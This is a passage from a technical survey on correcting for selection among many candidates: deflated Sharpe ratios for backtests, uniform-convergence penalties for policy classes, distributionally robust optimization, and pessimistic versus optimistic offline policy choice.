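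Applied directly, the bound does not account for a shared error. When errors are equally correlated, each of $N$ equal candidates still wins with probability $1/N$, so the mutual information is still $\ln N$. The analyst has to subtract the shared error first, which is allowed because it averages zero, and then apply the bound to the remaining errors. Their width is $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$ rather than $\sigma$, so the bound now reflects the correlation.

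Adding randomness to the selection can also lower the mutual information. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates with a real signal among 100,000 without one, and compared picking the 100 highest estimates with picking 100 at random in a way that favored high estimates. When the signal was between one and four standard errors, the random selection had much less bias, but fewer of its picks were real signals. With stronger signals, nearly all the picks from both methods were real, and the random selection still had less bias.

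Mutual information is hard to use in practice, mainly because it depends on the unknown true values. Russo and Zou estimated it for one selection method by resampling the data. But resampling treats observed differences as real, which can make a lucky winner seem more secure than it is.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

A widely used correction in finance uses the number of candidates as an input. An analyst backtests a trading strategy by trying it on historical prices, then measures its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Computers can backtest millions of strategies, and investors usually see only the best.

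Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this selection and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. Their method starts with the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ worthless strategies would reach on average:

$$SR^* = s\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{Ne}\right)\right].$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials, $\gamma$ is again Euler's constant, and $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $q$. The bracketed term is the mean of a Gumbel distribution fitted to the largest of $N$ normal errors. For 100 trials it gives 2.53, compared with the exact value of 2.51.

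The deflated Sharpe ratio then measures how far the winner's Sharpe ratio $SR$ exceeds this bar:

$$DSR=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR-SR^*)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\,SR+\frac{g_4-1}{4}SR^2}}\right),$$

where $T$ is now the number of returns, $g_3$ their skewness and $g_4$ their kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme returns are. Despite its name, the result is a confidence level between 0 and 1. López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, require more than 0.95 for a test at the 5% level. It isn't the probability that the strategy works, a confusion that López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list among five common errors.

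With normal returns and a spread $s$ that reflects only noise, a strategy with a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.10 over 1,000 days (about 1.6 annualized) has a confidence level of 99.9% if it was the only one tried. The level falls to 94% if it was the best of 10 and to 74% if it was the best of 100.

A short test period makes the bar very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) evaluates trading strategies over 139 days after 545 recorded trials, which puts the bar at 0.26 per day, or about 4 annualized. None of the strategies came close to it. The number of trials later rose to 1,620, but over the same 139 days this would raise the bar only to about 0.29 per day.

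Deflation corrects only for luck. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) built a strategy that used future prices. Its Sharpe ratio of 35 passed every test for overfitting because its success came from those prices rather than from luck.

### How many independent trials?

The formula assumes independent trials, but an analyst who backtests 100 strategies has often tried small variations on a few ideas. López de Prado and Lewis group the strategies by the correlation of their returns and count each group as one trial. Their algorithm tries every number of groups, keeps the grouping that best separates similar strategies from dissimilar ones, and then regroups the parts that came out poorly. The analyst combines each group into one portfolio and calculates $s$ from the portfolios' Sharpe ratios. In simulations with 20 to 160 strategies, the algorithm often found the correct number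 of groups.

Those simulated strategies were the easiest case, with high correlations within groups and low ones between them. A group can also have an effective breadth well above one. For example, 10,000 variations with a correlation of 0.9 count as a single group but inflate the winner's score as much as five or six independent trials would.

*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) estimates the number of independent trials from the eigenvalues of the correlations between the strategies' settings. These eigenvalues show how many separate directions the search covered. The Kish size, $N/(1+(N-1)\bar r)$, is another estimate, where $N$ is the number of trials and $\bar r$ is the average correlation. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, applied several such measures to strategy searches by language models. About 100 trials amounted to 6 to 8 independent ones by an eigenvalue method,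 10 to 32 by the Kish size, and 22 to 44 by a count of distinct hypotheses.

These measures disagree partly because the Kish size describes how precisely an average of correlated values can be known, while selection depends on the maximum. Suppose 100 equally good strategies consist of ten groups of ten exact copies. The average correlation is 0.09, and the Kish size and effective breadth are both 10. If instead every pair has a correlation of 0.09, the Kish size is still 10, but the effective breadth is about 73. In this second case, an analyst who used the Kish size would set the bar at 1.5 standard errors when luck alone produces 2.4.

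Near-copies can also lower the bar by reducing the measured spread $s$. Gençay shows that adding a strategy with an exactly average score to $N$ others reduces $s$ by a fraction of about $1/(2N)$, while the bracket in the formula grows by only about $1/(2N\ln N)$. With 100 trials, $s$ falls by 0.5% and the bracket grows by 0.1%, so the bar drops. Gençay therefore uses the full number of trials and doesn't let $s$ fall below a preset minimum. Using the full number is usually too cautious, but it is harder to get wrong.

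### From backtest to live trading

*Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) compared backtests with later results for 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks had sold to clients. The median strategy lost 73% of its Sharpe ratio after it went live. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the strategies came from 15 banks, and that the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 in live trading between 2005 and 2015.

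Selection could explain a drop of this size. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, so a difference of 0.89 is about 2.8 standard errors for a ten-year backtest. Choosing the best of about 250 independent, equally good strategies would produce that much inflation. With a five-year backtest, about 27 would be enough. A computer can easily test either number of strategies. But the comparison can't separate selection from other causes, such as changing markets or competitors copying a strategy, because it doesn't include how many versions each bank tried.

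Many investors halve the Sharpe ratio of a backtest. Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* (2015) calls this a serious mistake, because the right discount depends on the number of tests and the strength of the result. Their method also requires an assumption about past tests, and they use published research as a guide. Researchers had tried at least 316 factors to explain differences in stock returns, but that count omits unpublished failures.

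### Trials that nobody recorded

For their comparison of bank strategies, Suhonen and colleagues started with a database of about 3,000 and kept only those with enough data, according to MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). Products that banks withdrew seem to have done worse. Risk.net's *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* reports that their Sharpe ratios fell by 90%, compared with 73% for strategies still running. A record of only the surviving products therefore makes backtests look more reliable than they were.

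Missing trials also make the correction too small, by an amount that depends on the fraction missing. If an analyst tried 200 strategies and recorded 100, the bar is 2.51 standard errors when it should be 2.75. If the analyst tried 1,000 and recorded 10, the bar is 1.54 when it should be 3.24, and a typical lucky winner will look like a real discovery. The error is worse if the analyst kept only the good results, because their scores are closer together, which makes $s$ too small as well.

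López de Prado and Lewis write that researchers commonly hide the number of trials or fail to track it, for reasons ranging from negligence to fraud, and that without this number nobody can judge whether a discovery is real. Gençay's system avoids the problem by running every strategy through a single program that records each test automatically. When the history is already incomplete, *QuantCortex* (2026) presents its results as conditional on the strategies in the study and does not claim to have corrected for the whole search.

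## How large a penalty does a whole class of policies require?

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each case, such as whether a patient gets a drug. A learning method chooses from a set of policies called a policy class, which is often too large to list, and usually scores all of them on the same data. With 10,000 observations of an outcome between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.012 is enough to protect the estimate of one policy named in advance. Protecting the estimates of a million policies at once requires a penalty of 0.029.

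Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* that a guarantee for one policy fixed in advance does not cover a policy chosen for its high score. To cover the chosen policy, the analyst needs uniform convergence, a guarantee that the estimated values of all policies in the class are close to their true values at the same time.

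### Counting the policies

Suppose the class has $N$ policies, and each policy's estimate is the average of $n$ independent outcomes between 0 and 1. The error in one outcome lies within an interval of length 1, so it is sub-Gaussian with a width of at most 1/2. Averaging divides the width by $\sqrt n$. Putting the new width, $1/(2\sqrt n)$, into the limit on large sub-Gaussian errors gives Hoeffding's inequality:

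$$P(\text{estimate}-\text{true value}\ge x)\;\le\; e^{-2nx^2}.$$

The union bound extends this to the whole class. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any of the $N$ estimates is too high by $x$ or more is at most $Ne^{-2nx^2}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $x$ gives the penalty:

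$$x=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Subtracting $x$ from every estimate gives $N$ lower confidence bounds that all hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. The chosen policy's bound is one of them, so it holds with at least that probability however the analyst chose the policy. This guarantee allows any correlation between the errors of different policies.

The table uses $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. Its last row is for policies made of a thousand yes-or-no settings.

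| Policies in the class | Penalty | Smallest safe penalty if policies are independent and equally good | Observations that would keep the penalty at 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 33,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 56,000 |
| $2^{1000}$ | 0.19 | 0.18 | 2.3 million |

A class of $2^{1000}$ policies requires a penalty only about 15 times as large as the penalty for a single policy.

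To keep the penalty constant, the number of observations must grow in proportion to $\ln(N/\delta)$. Here each tenfold increase in the size of the class requires about 7,700 more observations, and each extra yes-or-no setting, which doubles the class, requires about 2,300. The same observations can be used for every policy, so this requires far fewer than testing $N$ web pages, where each page needs its own visitors.

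### Why the logarithm remains

The union bound is nearly tight when the policies' errors are independent, even though it adds up the chances of error as if no two errors ever happened together.

If $N$ forecasters predict $n$ coin flips by tossing their own coins, each has a true success rate of one half, and their errors are independent. If $p$ is the chance that one forecaster's record is too high by more than $x$, the chance that at least one record is too high by that much is $1-(1-p)^N$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires a $p$ of about $\delta/N$ or less. Hoeffding's inequality overstates $p$ by a factor of only about 10 for a thousand forecasters and 13 for a million. Such a factor makes little difference inside the logarithm, so the smallest safe penalty is only slightly below $\sqrt{\ln(N/\delta)/(2n)}$, as the table's third column shows.

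A penalty must therefore include the logarithm to be safe for every class of $N$ policies. A smaller penalty can be safe for a particular class, for example if most of its policies are near-copies or if, in Russo and Zou's terms, the choice depends little on the errors.

### Classes with infinitely many policies

If a policy has a setting that can take any value, such as a dose, the class is infinite and so is $\ln N$, which therefore can't be used to set the penalty. But policies with nearly the same dose have nearly the same errors, so statisticians have several ways to measure how many really different policies a class contains.

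The most direct is the covering number. It is the smallest number of policies such that every policy in the class scores within $\epsilon$ of one of them on every possible observation. The analyst applies the union bound to these representatives, then adds $2\epsilon$, because a policy can differ from its representative by $\epsilon$ in its estimate and by another $\epsilon$ in its true value. For policies with $k$ continuous settings, Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, give the standard limit on the covering number,

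$$\left(1+\frac{DL}{\epsilon}\right)^k,$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between two choices of the settings and $L$ is the most that an outcome can change per unit of distance. With $DL=1$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and ten settings, about $10^{30}$ representatives are enough. For 10,000 observations, the total penalty is 0.062. In general it grows roughly as $\sqrt{k\ln n/n}$, and a more careful argument with covers at many scales removes the $\ln n$.

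The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $v$ of a class of yes-or-no policies is the size of the largest set of cases that the class "shatters". A class shatters a set of $m$ cases if its policies can produce all $2^m$ patterns of yes and no decisions on them. Rules that treat every patient whose risk score is above some threshold have a dimension of 1, because no threshold treats the lower-scoring of two patients without also treating the other. Rules that compare a weighted sum of $k$ features with a threshold have a dimension of $k+1$.

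A class of dimension $v$ can produce at most $(em/v)^v$ patterns on $m$ cases when $m$ is at least $v$, which is far fewer than $2^m$ if $m$ is large. We can't apply the union bound directly to these patterns, because they depend on which cases happen to be in the data. The proof gets around this with an imaginary second sample of the same size. If a policy's estimate is far from the truth, it is probably also far from the policy's estimate on the second sample. Comparing the two samples involves only $2n$ cases and therefore a limited number of patterns. For each pattern, randomly swapping cases between the samples shows how unlikely a large difference between the two estimates is. In the resulting bound, $v\ln(2en/v)$ replaces $\ln N$. Here too, a finer argument removes the logarithm, leaving a penalty of order $\sqrt{v/n}$.

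*Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses the Natarajan dimension for policies with more than two actions. This is the largest number of cases for which we can pick two different actions per case such that the class contains a policy for every combination of them. Mathematicians have found finite upper bounds on it for classes including linear rules, decision trees and neural networks.

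Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Give each of the $n$ observations a random sign $s_i$, either +1 or −1, and find the policy whose outcomes match the signs best:

$$R=E\left[\max_{f}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i f(x_i)\right],$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the outcome of policy $f$ on observation $i$. With a single policy, $R$ is zero, since the signs average out. If the class can produce any pattern of zeros and ones, $R$ is 1/2, because some policy scores 1 exactly where the sign is positive. The largest overestimate in the class averages at most $2R$, and adding $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ gives a penalty that fails with a probability of at most $\delta$.

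For classes with VC dimension $v$, the Rademacher complexity $R$ is at most of order $\sqrt{v/n}$, but can be much smaller. Duchi and Namkoong's examples include linear rules, which depend on a weighted sum of features. If the weight and feature vectors both have limited length, $R$ is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the number of features. Rules with a million features then need no larger penalty than rules with ten, although their VC dimension is about 90,000 times as high. If the limits instead apply to the sum of the absolute weights and to the largest single feature, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(2k)/n}$, where $k$ is the number of features.

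### Penalties that depend on a prior

The union bound doesn't require an equal share of the failure probability for each policy. Before seeing the data, an analyst can give each policy $i$ a prior weight $p_i$, with weights that sum to at most 1, and allow its bound to fail with probability $\delta p_i$. The failures still add up to at most $\delta$, and the penalty for policy $i$ becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p_i)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

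This is an Occam bound, named after the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The size of the class no longer appears in the bound, so the class can be infinite, as long as its members can be listed. Equal weights of $1/N$ give the earlier formula. A common choice is $p_i=2^{-b}$, where $b$ is the number of bits needed to describe the policy in a code chosen in advance. A policy that takes 20 bits to describe has a penalty of 0.029, the same as a policy from a class of a million.

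Suppose the thousand yes-or-no settings all have default values, and the analyst's prior gives each one a 1% chance of differing from its default. With 10,000 observations, the penalty is 0.026 for the default policy, 0.054 for a policy that changes ten settings, and 0.34 for one that changes 500. Compared with the equal-weights penalty of 0.19 for every policy, this prior lowers the penalty for policies with up to 148 changes and raises it for the rest, so it helps if good policies are likely to be near the default. An analyst who chose the weights after seeing the results could put all the weight on the winner, which would remove the correction for the search.

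Structural risk minimization, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed, applies the same idea to whole classes. The analyst orders the classes by complexity, for example decision trees with one split, two splits and so on, and divides the failure probability among them in advance. Each policy's penalty combines the complexity of its class with a small term for the choice of class. If class $j$ gets a share of $1/(j(j+1))$, the term for the tenth class adds only $\ln 110$, about 4.7, to the logarithm in the penalty. The analyst then picks the policy with the highest estimate after subtracting the penalty.

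PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to an analyst who draws a policy at random from a distribution $Q$. Aouali and colleagues give a version that goes back to David McAllester in 1998. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and a prior $P$ fixed in advance, the penalty for the average value under $Q$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average under $Q$ of the logarithm of the ratio of $Q$'s probability to $P$'s. The bound holds for every $Q$ at once, including one chosen after seeing the data.

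If $Q$ puts everything on a single policy, the relative entropy is $\ln(1/p_i)$, and the result is an Occam bound with a slightly larger constant. If $P$ is even over a million policies and $Q$ is even over the best thousand, the relative entropy is $\ln 1000$. The penalty is then 0.028, compared with 0.033 for a single policy under the same formula. For policies with continuous settings, $P$ and $Q$ are often normal distributions with the same standard deviation $s$ in every setting. The relative entropy is then the squared distance between their centers divided by $2s^2$, so what matters is how far learning moved the settings and how precisely they must be set. (Averaged over data sets, the smallest relative entropy that any fixed prior can achieve is the mutual information in Russo and Zou's bound.)

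### Sets that contain the true distribution

Distributionally robust optimization bases its protection on the data rather than on the set of possible decisions. A retailer deciding how much to stock doesn't know the probability distribution of demand, but past sales narrow it down. The retailer forms an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions reasonably close to the data, and values each stocking plan by its average profit under the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan.

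Suppose the set contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then, by a theorem in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), the worst-case values are, with at least that probability, valid lower bounds for all decisions simultaneously. This is because, when the true distribution is in the set, a decision's worst-case value can't exceed its value under the true distribution. The bounds can fail only if the set misses the true distribution, and the probability of that is the same whether the retailer compares two plans or a billion. The same guarantee covers plans invented later.

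The penalty then depends on how large the set of distributions must be. One such set is a ball around the observed data in Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If a decision's value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in the data, a ball of radius $r$ lowers its worst-case value by at most $rL$. To contain the truth with high probability given $n$ observations, the radius must shrink no faster than about $n^{-1/d}$, where $d > 2$ is the number of uncertain quantities. Halving the radius therefore takes $2^d$ times as much data. For a retailer with ten products, that is 1,024 times as much, whereas halving a Hoeffding penalty takes only four times as much. Kuhn and colleagues call this dependence on dimension fundamental because the rate is essentially the best possible.

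The dimension matters less when decisions depend on the data only in a simple way. In linear prediction, for example, the relevant uncertainty is a single weighted sum, and Kuhn and colleagues report that researchers recovered the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate by working with that sum.

Another kind of ball uses relative entropy. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, consider a quantity with $m$ possible outcomes. They include every distribution $P$ for which the relative entropy $D(\hat P\,\|\,P)$ is at most $r$, where $\hat P$ contains the observed frequencies. The chosen decision turns out worse than its worst-case value with a probability of at most

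$$(n+1)^m e^{-rn}.$$

This is another union bound, but over data instead of policies. Each of the $m$ outcomes occurs between 0 and $n$ times, so there are at most $(n+1)^m$ possible tables of counts. Each table that is more than $r$ away from the truth has probability at most $e^{-rn}$.

With ten possible outcomes, 10,000 observations and a 5% failure probability, $r$ is 0.0095. A policy that succeeded half the time then has a penalty of 0.069. Counting tables therefore gives a much smaller penalty here than counting policies, which gives 0.19 for $2^{1000}$ policies. With a thousand possible outcomes, $r$ is 0.92, and the lower bound for the same policy falls from 0.43 to 0.04.

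Van Parys and colleagues also prove that this ball is no more pessimistic than it needs to be for the failure probability to shrink as $e^{-rn}$. Any method that depends continuously on the observed frequencies and gives a more favorable forecast, even for one possible data set, must have a failure probability that shrinks more slowly than this under some true distribution. However, if $r$ stays fixed as data accumulate, the penalty never goes away. Keeping the failure probability fixed instead lets $r$ shrink roughly as $m\ln n/n$.

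Relative entropy works poorly for continuous quantities such as temperature. The observed data are separate points, and a continuous distribution gives each point a probability of zero, so its relative entropy from the data is infinite. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that a relative-entropy ball around the data therefore contains the true distribution with probability zero, while a Wasserstein ball of the right size can contain it. Liu, Van Parys and Lam combine the two distances in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023). They show that plain relative entropy can fail to protect all decisions at once when outcomes are continuous, and that the combined version restores the protection.

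### Smaller sets sized to the policy class

An ambiguity set that contains the true distribution protects every possible decision, which is more than most analysts need. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that containing the true distribution is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. A much smaller set can be enough if it only has to protect the decisions in one class, though its radius then depends on the complexity of that class.

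Duchi and Namkoong use a ball that contains only reweighted versions of the observed data. With $n$ observations and new weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, the condition is

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n (nw_i-1)^2\le\rho.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst weights lower a policy's average by $\sqrt{2\rho}$ estimated standard errors, as long as no weight has to be negative. The robust method is therefore equivalent to an ordinary penalty. With $\rho=\ln(N/\delta)$, the penalty is $\sqrt{2\ln(N/\delta)}$ standard errors, which equals the Hoeffding penalty when outcomes have a standard deviation of 1/2. For a class with $k$ continuous settings, Duchi and Namkoong set $\rho=\ln(2/\delta)+k\ln(2nDL)$, where the second term comes from the covering number.

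*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) proves that a Wasserstein ball with a radius of about $1/\sqrt n$ can protect a whole class of policies, up to a remainder of about $1/n$. The penalty for each policy is roughly the radius times the sensitivity of the policy's value to small changes in the data. The guarantee also depends on the complexity of the class, measured by covering numbers or a version of Rademacher complexity.

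| Ball around the data | Contains the truth | Approximate penalty | What increases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, covering the truth | yes | $n^{-1/d}$ for $d>2$ | number $d$ of uncertain quantities |
| Relative entropy | yes, for finitely many outcomes | $\sqrt{m\ln n/n}$ | number $m$ of possible outcomes |
| Reweighted data | not required | $\sqrt{k\ln n/n}$ | complexity of the policy class, here $k$ settings |
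| Wasserstein, sized to the class | not required | $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms | complexity of the policy class |

A retailer with two uncertain quantities and an enormous menu of plans should make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution. Sizing the ball to the class of policies requires a much smaller penalty when there are hundreds of uncertain quantities and only a few simple rules to choose from.

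### When the bounds are too loose

A penalty is useless when it is as large as the range of possible values. For policies with a million yes-or-no settings and 10,000 observations, the union bound gives a penalty of 5.9, though no outcome can exceed 1. The method may still have found a good policy, but the bound provides no evidence of it.

Loose constants in the proofs also make the penalties much larger. For yes-or-no rules based on ten features, which have a VC dimension of 11, the penalty would be around 0.03 by the rate $\sqrt{v/n}$, but a common textbook version of the VC bound gives 0.28. Duchi and Namkoong's theorem requires a $\rho$ at least nine times as large as the logarithm it has to cover. For a million policies whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1/2, the full penalty is about 0.15, whereas Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give 0.029. Liu and colleagues add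 that the complexity of a class can be hard to estimate, or even to prove finite. Gao writes that in practice analysts often set the radius by cross-validation, which means testing several values on held-out parts of the data.

Hoeffding's inequality is especially loose for rare outcomes, because it uses only their range. The empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil uses the observed variance $\hat V$ as well. Its penalty is

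$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2N/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Suppose a million policies for placing advertisements each have 100,000 observations, and the best has a click rate of about 1%. Hoeffding's penalty is 0.0092, almost as large as the click rate itself, while the Bernstein penalty is 0.0023.

The range is a more serious problem when the data come from a different policy. If a website showed an advertisement to 1% of visitors at random, an analyst can estimate the value of showing it to everyone by weighting those visitors' outcomes by 100. The weighted outcomes range from 0 to 100, so the Hoeffding penalty for a single policy rises from 0.012 to 1.2. Jin and colleagues instead multiply each policy's estimated standard error by a factor for the complexity of the class, so the penalty differs between policies and can affect which one is chosen as well as the forecast.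 Other methods keep the variance but drop the covering number from the penalty because it is hard to calculate. Aouali and colleagues observe that such shortcuts often have no guarantee.

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, reduce the influence of large weights. With $w_i$ now the weight and $y_i$ the outcome of observation $i$, their estimate is

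$$\hat V_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\ln(1+\lambda w_i y_i)}{\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=0.01$, a success with a weight of 1 counts as almost exactly 1, but one with a weight of 100 counts as only 69. However large the weights are, the true value $V$ is at least $\hat V_\lambda-\ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda n)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This follows from the product of the $n$ factors $1+\lambda w_iy_i$, which averages $(1+\lambda V)^n$ and so at most $e^{n\lambda V}$. A positive quantity is more than $1/\delta$ times its average with probability at most $\delta$, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

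If half of the website's visitors would respond to the advertisement, smoothing lowers the estimate by about 0.15 on average, and the remaining penalty is 0.03 with 10,000 observations. A total penalty of 0.18 is far more useful than one of 1.2. For a finite class of $N$ policies, the union bound again replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(N/\delta)$, so a million policies raise the remaining penalty from 0.03 to 0.17.

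## When does a larger penalty change the choice, and when only the forecast?

Subtracting the same penalty from every estimate never changes which candidate comes first. If three web pages have estimated conversion rates of 6%, 5% and 4%, a penalty of 1.5 percentage points lowers these to 4.5%, 3.5% and 2.5%, and the first page still ranks first. The penalty makes the forecast more realistic, but regret is unchanged because the choice is the same.

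The Hoeffding penalty for a policy class changes the forecast but not the choice, because it is the same for every policy. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, call the result a "uniformly blurred view" of the class. An analyst who replaces the penalty for a thousand policies with the larger penalty for a million will forecast a lower value but recommend the same policy.

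An equal penalty can still change the choice when a default option has a known value. Suppose the retailer's current page has a known conversion rate of 5%. The best new page has a forecast rate of 6% before the penalty and 4.5% after it, so the retailer keeps the current page.

### When some estimates are noisier

A larger penalty can also reorder the candidates if their estimates differ in precision. Each candidate's penalty is then $c$ times its standard error, where $c=\sqrt{2\ln(N/\delta)}$ increases with the search breadth $N$.

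Suppose candidate A has an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1, and candidate B has an estimate of 13 with a standard error of 2. Subtracting $c$ standard errors from each estimate gives lower confidence bounds of $10-c$ and $13-2c$, so B has the higher bound if $c$ is below 3 and A has the higher bound if $c$ is above 3. With a failure probability of 5%, $c$ is 2.72 for two candidates and 3.90 for a hundred. B is therefore chosen if A and B are the only candidates, but A is chosen if the search also included 98 others, even if all of those were far too poor to be chosen.

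In general, the order of two candidates flips when $c$ passes the difference between their estimates divided by the difference between their standard errors. A noisy candidate loses a small lead early but keeps a large one until the search is very broad.

### A proven option against many untested ones

Suppose a proven option is worth exactly 1, and $N$ untested options are each worth 0. The decision-maker knows the proven option's value but has only estimates of the others, which are independent and normally distributed with a standard error of 1.

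With a fixed penalty of 2 standard errors, an untested option beats the proven one if its estimate is above 3. Any single option has about a 1 in 740 chance of an estimate that high. The chance that at least one option exceeds 3 is 13% with 100 options, 74% with 1,000, and practically 100% with 10,000.

The penalty $\sqrt{2\ln(N/\delta)}$ prevents this because it grows with the search. With $\delta=0.05$, it is 3.90 for 100 options and 4.45 for 1,000. An untested option would then have to be overestimated by 4.90 or 5.45 standard errors to win. The chance that at least one is overestimated by that much is about 1 in 20,000 with 100 options and 1 in 40,000 with 1,000. Both chances are far below 5%, partly because the proven option has a lead of 1. Someone who knew the true values could use a penalty of 2.88 for 1,000 options and still fail only 5% of the time.

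Suppose there is one more untested option, truly worth 3. Its estimate is equally likely to be above or below 3, so under the fixed penalty it has an even chance of looking better than the proven option. Under the larger penalty for 1,000 options, its estimate would have to be above 5.45, which has a probability of 0.7%. The decision-maker would therefore almost always pass over the best option and choose the proven one, which is worth 1.

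| Worthless untested options | Penalty in standard errors | Average value obtained | Average value if one more option is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.87 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 3.90 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.26 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.45 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The better penalty depends on how likely it is that a good untested option exists. With 100 worthless options, the fixed penalty does better on average if that probability is above 13%. With 1,000, the probability has to be above 71%, because many more worthless options then look good by luck.

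### Optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied whether pessimism is the best rule in general. A decision-maker has $k$ options and $n_i$ past observations of option $i$, cannot collect more data, and must pick one option. The true averages $\mu_i$ lie between 0 and 1, and the observations are independent with sub-Gaussian errors of width 1. Each rule picks the option with the highest value of

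$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the observed average. With $\beta=\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$, setting $\alpha=-\beta$ gives the pessimistic rule, $\alpha=0$ the neutral or "greedy" rule, and $\alpha=+\beta$ an optimistic rule that favors options with little data. Optimism is common in problems where the decision-maker keeps learning, because trying an uncertain option produces information. It seems pointless here, where the choice is final. If all options have equally many observations, the three rules make the same choice.

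The first result is a lower limit on regret that applies to every possible rule. Number the options from the fewest observations to the most. Then every rule has some set of true values for which its average regret is at least

$$c\,\max_{m}\sqrt{\frac{\max(1,\ln m)}{n_m}},$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. To prove it, Xiao and colleagues hide one slightly better option at random among $m$ equally poor ones. If its advantage is around $\sqrt{\ln m/n_m}$, one of the others will often look just as good by luck, and even the best possible rule will often pick wrongly. The logarithm therefore limits how well anyone can choose, and no penalty can remove it.

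The second result is that any $\alpha$ between $-\beta$ and $+\beta$ comes close to this limit in the worst case. For a suitable $\delta$, regret is at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{\min_i n_i}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every observed average is within $\beta/\sqrt{n_i}$ of the true value. The rule adjusts each average by at most the same amount, so each option's score is within $2\beta/\sqrt{n_i}$ of its true value. The option with the highest score is then worse than the best option by at most twice the largest of these errors. This argument holds whether the adjustment is upward or downward.

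The worst case can't distinguish the rules because it depends on the option with the least data. Xiao and colleagues therefore derived a separate bound for each rule. The options are numbered from best to worst, $\Delta_i$ is how far option $i$ is behind the best, and $w_i=2\beta/\sqrt{n_i}$ is twice the penalty. Each bound also includes a small extra term $\delta$.

| Rule | Upper bound on regret | When the bound is small |
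|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | $\min_i\,(\Delta_i+w_i)$ | some good option has plenty of data |
| Optimistic | $\min_i\,(\Delta_i+\max_{j>i}w_j)$ | every option worse than some good one has plenty of data |
| Greedy | $\min_i\,(\Delta_i+\tfrac12w_i+\tfrac12\max_{j>i}w_j)$ | both: a good option and all the worse ones have plenty of data |

The proven-option example fits the first row. The proven option is worth 2 less than the best option, and its estimate has no error, so the pessimistic rule can lose at most about 2, and it loses nearly that much. Without the option worth 3, the proven option is the best, and the most the rule can lose is close to zero.

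### Why pessimism wins more often among many options

Suppose that $m$ of the $k$ options, picked at random, have unlimited data and the rest have one observation each. The pessimistic rule's bound is then the gap between the best option overall and the best of the well-measured ones. The optimistic rule's bound is at least the gap to the worst of the poorly measured ones, since that option may look excellent by luck. Pessimism therefore has the smaller bound unless every well-measured option is worse than every poorly measured one. Only one of the possible selections has this property, so the probability that pessimism has the smaller bound is at least

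$$1-\frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

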